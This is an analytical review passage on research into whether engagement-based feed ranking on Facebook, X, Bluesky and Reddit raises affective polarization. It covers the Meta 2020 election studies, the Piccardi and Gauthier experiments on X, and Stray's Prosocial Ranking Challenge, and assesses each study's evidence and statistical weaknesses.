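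For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues had 806 American Twitter users install a browser extension in February 2023. It collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm had chosen for each person. The researchers compared these with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

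The algorithm's tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents than those in the chronological feed, both by 0.24 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much the tweets normally vary, and 0.24 is a modest shift.) Anger in political tweets was 0.75 standard deviations higher, a large difference. Readers said the algorithm's tweets made them feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations. They also preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed to the ones the algorithm chose, so the algorithm wasn't simply giving people the politics they wanted.

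The study, which Milli and colleagues published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, is good evidence that Twitter's ranking showed people more hostility than they had chosen to follow. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and they judged each tweet right after reading it, so the change in their feelings may have lasted only a minute. Stray's center at Berkeley funded the work.

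In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2026, William Brady and colleagues went further by building the feeds themselves. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* summarizes the study. They recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders create custom feeds, and randomly gave each person one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by engagement, another was chronological, and the third reduced the influence of extreme users.

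Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a figure of 57.3% for political posts alone after the election. People with the engagement feed also perceived more dislike of the other party among others in their network. Bluesky leans left, so these results may not apply to other platforms.

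The engagement feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. This is weak evidence against Stray's third step, because the experiment changed what people read and not how far their own posts traveled. A participant who wrote something vicious got no extra reward for it. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* found some sign of imitation in four studies with 7,295 people. Participants who used a simulated engagement feed overestimated how common moral and emotional political posts were, and this was linked to a greater intention to write such posts. However, intentions are weaker evidence than actual posts, and imitating others is a different process from seeking a larger audience.

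The Bluesky study also helps explain how a platform can reward posts that most users don't engage with. Brady told Kellogg Insight that hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic content, and that small groups did most of the posting and responding. If an algorithm treats their activity as a sign of general interest, these groups can determine what everyone else sees.

### Harassment and manipulation

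Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri name a second harm, which comes from people who already want conflict and deliberately deepen divisions for their own ends. These "conflict entrepreneurs", as peacebuilders call them, may run networks of fake accounts, spread false rumors or organize the harassment of opponents.

In 2014 a rumor spread on Facebook that two Muslim men in Mandalay, Myanmar, had raped a young Buddhist woman. A mob gathered outside the accused men's teashop, and two people died in the clashes. More recently, one of the three co-authors has seen a growing number of YouTube channels spreading disinformation about Myanmar. Many of the people running them are in Cambodia and Vietnam and do it for advertising money.

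Engagement ranking is only part of this problem. Fake accounts can exploit it by liking and sharing a post until the algorithm ranks it as popular. But harassers mainly need a platform that lets strangers contact anyone, and rumors can spread without any ranking. WhatsApp reduced the spread of inflammatory rumors by limiting how many groups a user could forward a message to at once. A chronological feed might even help someone who posts all day. So, as a separate remedy, Stray and his co-authors propose making new and untrusted accounts earn some trust before they can reach many strangers.

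### Does divisive content make people more hostile?

Most of this evidence is about what content spreads. It could all be true even if people dismiss the angry posts they read and feel the same about their neighbors as before.

Stray and his co-authors answer with laboratory research and reports from peacebuilders. Psychologists can reliably make people dislike another group by frightening them about it, making the groups compete, or showing them that their peers dislike it. Some studies find that people who get their politics mainly from digital media come to see hate speech as normal. In Lebanon, peacebuilders found posts blaming Syrian refugees for the country's problems at a time when UN agencies were reporting more tension between refugees and locals. People in local civic groups told the peacebuilders the posts were affecting attitudes.

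The laboratory studies show that divisive content can change feelings, but not how much a slightly angrier feed changes them over a year. The Lebanese case is also hard to interpret because tension on the streets both causes angry posts and results from them. Milli's result helps a little because it connects the algorithm's choices to how real users felt, if only briefly. Together, these findings make harm plausible but don't show how large it is. The 2020 election studies altered people's feeds and found no detectable change in attitudes.

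### Why quitting Facebook is a poor test

If Facebook makes people hostile, those who leave it should become less so. Two experiments tested this and got opposite results. Before the 2018 midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to stay off Facebook for four weeks. An index of political polarization fell by 0.16 standard deviations. As Stray told Hendrix, this was issue polarization. The experiment found no clear effect on affective polarization.

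Nejla Asimovic and colleagues ran the other experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, during a week of remembrance for the genocide there. People who left Facebook ended up with a lower opinion of other ethnic groups than people who stayed. Stray's explanation is that their offline social circles were very uniform, so Facebook had been giving them contact with other groups that they didn't get in daily life.

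Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri reply that neither experiment could measure the full effect of the incentive. Someone who quits for a month still lives among politicians and publishers who write for everyone else's feed, and among friends who repeat what they read there. They are right. Quitting also removes the friends, groups and advertisements on the platform along with the ranking, so the American result can't confirm the argument about rewards and the Bosnian result can't refute it.

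A reply like this could make the argument impossible to disprove, but researchers could test it by reading parties' posts, without surveying voters. If the Polish party's estimate is right, parties that relied heavily on Facebook should have become more negative after the 2018 change than parties that didn't. Their posts should also have become milder once Facebook stopped rewarding comments and shares on political content.

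Stray and his co-authors still don't claim that social media is the main driver of conflict, or that it does more harm than good, since it also seems to increase political knowledge and participation. They point out that people used radio to escalate violence in Rwanda long before Facebook. But they call the dynamics they describe "significant drivers of destructive conflict". That goes further than their evidence, which shows that ranking rewards hostility but doesn't include an estimate of how much conflict results.

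## Experiments that change what people see in their feeds

Researchers can test whether ranking makes people more hostile by changing some users' feeds, leaving others alone, and then asking both groups how they feel about the other party. The best-known experiments of this kind took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Meta, which owns both platforms, designed the experiments with 17 outside academics, whom it did not pay. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, judged the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence.

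### The Meta election studies

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Prithvi Iyer, 2023) describes three experiments that changed people's feeds for about three months. One replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, and people then spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw almost half as much uncivil content, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds.

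Another experiment hid every reshared post. Its participants came from a pool of 193,880 adults who had accepted an invitation shown to 14.6 million Facebook users. With reshared posts hidden, feeds contained less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources. In the last experiment, which ran from September 24 to December 23, people saw about a third less content from friends, groups and pages that shared their politics. Most of the posts that replaced it came from sources on neither side.

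None of these changes had a detectable effect on affective polarization. Nor did the researchers find a change in issue polarization or ideological extremity.

In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg concluded that there was little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful affective polarization. The word "alone" makes this easy to defend, since few critics deny that politicians and television also contributed. But Clegg also said the results challenged the common claim that resharing drives polarization, and he was right about the effect of people's own feeds over three months.

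Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri objected that incentives act more slowly than this and affect everyone. An experiment can detect only differences between its groups. As a hypothetical example, suppose politicians who write for the algorithm have made everyone 5 points colder toward the other party, and a person's own feed adds another half point. The politicians affect both groups equally, so even a perfect experiment would find only the half point.

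The chronological-feed researchers acknowledged related limits. Three months may be too short, and people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) applies the argument about incentives to misinformation.

### Is the claim still possible to refute?

Ravi Iyer, Stray's co-author on the 2023 essay, made the same objection separately with Juliana Schroeder in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* (2023). They concede that nobody can randomly assign whole communities to live with or without a platform for years. They still think the broader evidence favors the view that partisan content can polarize society, even if short studies never detect it. This view deserves suspicion because null results from short studies can't count against it.

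Stray's objection explains why the harm could be large, but it gives no reason to think that it is. It also doesn't protect every version of the claim from the evidence. The Meta studies are good evidence against the idea that a person's own feed makes them much more hostile within three months than the alternatives tested would. Researchers could also test the claim about rewards by reading parties' posts, but that would not show how much those posts had changed the public's feelings.

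Iyer and Schroeder also argue that short product changes rarely shift survey measures of firmly held attitudes. They cite an internal Facebook study in which large changes to the algorithm did not change ratings of well-being. Later experiments on X have partly weakened this argument.

### Hostile posts and the algorithm on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the content of the feed more directly in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. They used an AI model to score political posts for eight warning signs, including animosity toward the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and treated a post as hostile if it had at least four. Such posts made up about 11% of the average participant's feed.

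The experiment lasted ten days, but the researchers changed the feeds only for the last seven. In one group, they pushed hostile posts so far down that people saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did. Those people ended up 2.1 points warmer toward the other party on the feeling thermometer. In a parallel experiment, extra hostile posts made people 2.5 points colder. Altogether, 1,256 people finished the study.

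These results are the clearest evidence here that hostile posts in a feed can make people dislike their opponents, but they are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so the experiment doesn't show how long the change lasted. Because the researchers recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, the average user might respond less.

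Still, attitudes moved within a week, so a short experiment can detect an effect if it changes the right thing. Stray now explains Meta's null results similarly. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, he writes that Meta most likely found no effect because it tested different algorithms. This explains the results better than the studies' short length does, but not completely, since Facebook's chronological feed nearly halved uncivil content without making people warmer.

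Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed shifted views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

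Turning the algorithm off for people who were used to it did not reverse the shift. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, and they keep following them after they switch to a chronological feed. Meta only turned its algorithm off, so it could have missed a lasting effect of this kind.

But the researchers detected no change in affective polarization whether they turned X's algorithm on or off, so the experiment doesn't show that the algorithm makes people dislike the other party. The main limitation is that only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed. These users had opted out of the platform's default, so they may respond to the algorithm differently from other people.

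### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray wanted to know whether a platform could do better than either its current algorithm or a chronological feed. He and his colleagues held a competition for new ranking algorithms, with $60,000 in prize money and a panel of academic judges. They tested three of the entries, along with two rankings they chose themselves that used software from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw helped pay for the tests of those two.

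Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer, the extension sent the text of the first few dozen posts to the team's server. The server returned them in a new order, in some cases with posts added or removed. The extension also sent the control group's posts to the server, which returned them unchanged, so that both groups had the same delay. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, and 9,386 people kept the extension for at least a week and answered at least one survey.

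Stray and colleagues measured affective polarization with an index that combined the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. The table compares each ranking with the control group. The first two columns of results are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks a result that chance alone would produce less than one time in 20.

| Ranking | What it did | Polarization | Reported experience | Minutes a day on X |
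|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a conservative praising a Democrat | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
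| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones an AI model expected both sides to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |

Averaged over all five rankings, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which was statistically significant. The gap on the thermometer shrank by 1.5 points from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues put American affective polarization at 0.6 points more each year over the past four decades, so the change equals

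1.5 ÷ 0.6 = 2.5 years of growth

This comparison helps convey the size of the effect, but it doesn't mean feeds caused those two and a half years of growth. It also makes a fall of less than 4% in the average gap sound larger than it is.

People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Stray says he doesn't know why. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev 2024), the team's preregistered plan, set the total across all three platforms as the main measure. The total fell by 0.19 minutes a day, which was not quite significant. Diverse Approval, the one ranking designed around what both parties would find engaging, reduced time on X by half a minute. On this evidence, a platform could adopt some of these rankings without losing much use, though the increase on X may not carry over to other platforms.

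Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. Stray suggests that news about the other side may be "just kind of a downer". Add News reduced polarization most but also worsened users' experience most, so a company that cares about both might prefer to promote bridging content and demote toxic posts.

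Well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence and people's beliefs about how much their opponents support violence did not change significantly. Even Add News did not improve knowledge of the news. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

### How firm is the result?

The 1.5-point figure is weaker than the headline suggests, because it isn't statistically significant on its own by the usual standard, although the result for the broader index is. Its standard error of 0.79 implies a range from a fall of 3 points, which would reverse five years' growth in polarization, to a rise of about 0.1, which would reverse none of it.

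A bigger problem is that the team registered ten primary outcomes and reported no correction for testing so many. If none of the rankings had any effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time. The simplest correction would require a p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if the rankings did nothing) below 0.005. The published figures imply p-values of about 0.02 for polarization and 0.002 for user experience. The reduction in polarization would therefore not be significant after the correction, though the worsening of user experience still would be.

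That correction may be too strict, since the team designed four of the five rankings to reduce polarization. All five estimates also point in the same direction, which is encouraging, but they all share a control group. If that group became more hostile by chance, every ranking would look effective.

The experiment can't show which ranking works best. Before it began, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions* said that groups of about 1,500 would be large enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, which is over twice the largest effect the experiment found. The Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility* calls the evidence for promoting civil posts alone "a single null result" and suggests that platforms may also need to demote hostile ones. That is plausible, but the difference between the two bridging rankings was too small to rule out chance.

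Only 3,739 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension answered the last survey. Dropout rates were similar in the control group and the other groups, so dropouts probably didn't create a false effect. But the people who remained were unusual in that they used Chrome on a computer and accepted software that altered their feeds, and 62% of them leaned Democratic.

The team also measured attitudes for less than the experiment's full six months. The last survey was in January, three to four months after most of the changes began. The analysis combines it with a survey from the week before the election, which more people answered. At the time of that earlier survey, the three rankings that added posts had been running on Facebook for only a week or two. Stray calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent", but these surveys cannot establish that.

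X users may contribute more to the effect than others. When Stray and colleagues excluded everyone who had used X before the changes, the effect fell to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. But it stayed at 0.027 when they excluded only people who used X for more than five minutes a week, so heavy X users can't explain the effect.

Stray compares his result with Piccardi's 2.1 points and the 0.96 points from Levy's news subscriptions, and sees the start of a replicable finding. The comparison with Piccardi is loose because Piccardi measured only warmth toward the other party, while about half of the change in Stray's experiment came from people cooling toward their own party. Still, in all three experiments, changing what people saw reduced hostility a little.

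### Would a platform see a larger effect?

Stray expects the effect would be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, for three reasons. First, the experiment changed only a small part of what participants saw. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and participants averaged only about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites by computer. Second, he expects less polarized users to share less polarizing posts, which would affect their friends. Third, politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently.

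All three reasons are sensible, but the experiment didn't test any of them. The last depends on the claim about rewards, and a few thousand people using a browser extension didn't noticeably change any politician's audience. Creators might also learn to write attacks that the software misclassifies as compassion or careful reasoning, which would reduce the benefit.

Stray and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University have since put some of these ideas into use in MySky, a feed they built for Bluesky. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces the feed, which had more than 60,000 daily users by September 2026. People can adjust how much it favors engaging posts and constructive ones. MySky shows that such a feed can attract users, but because they choose it and set it up themselves, comparing them with other people wouldn't show how it affects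 polarization.

### A cause and a place to intervene

If the effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge is real, it shows that people were less polarized with the new rankings than with the platforms' existing ones, but not that the existing rankings had made them more polarized. For example, Add News inserted articles that a person's feed would not otherwise have contained, and people became a little less hostile. This doesn't mean that they had been hostile because those articles were missing.

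Researchers would have to compare the default algorithmic feed with a neutral one to show that it raised polarization, and no feed is neutral. A chronological feed gives the most space to whoever posts most often. It is still the most common comparison, and neither Meta's researchers nor Gauthier and colleagues found more affective polarization with the algorithmic feed than with a chronological one.

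The experiment also doesn't show that engagement signals were responsible. To test that, researchers would have to change only the weight on predicted comments and shares, then measure how people feel about the other party. Facebook has changed those weights, but the leaked results cover reactions and content, not feelings toward the other party. Stray's team instead selected posts by content or source. Piccardi and colleagues found, in an exploratory analysis, that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. If that holds more widely, an algorithm could favor political posts because they are engaging, without giving hostile ones an extra boost.

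In 2021, Stray called recommender systems a useful place to intervene even if they weren't a primary driver of polarization, but he had little evidence that changing them would work. He now has some, though the effect is small and the result is statistically fragile. A platform that wants to reduce hostility can act on this evidence without settling who caused the problem, but a court or legislature would need a different kind of evidence to hold the platform responsible for past polarization.
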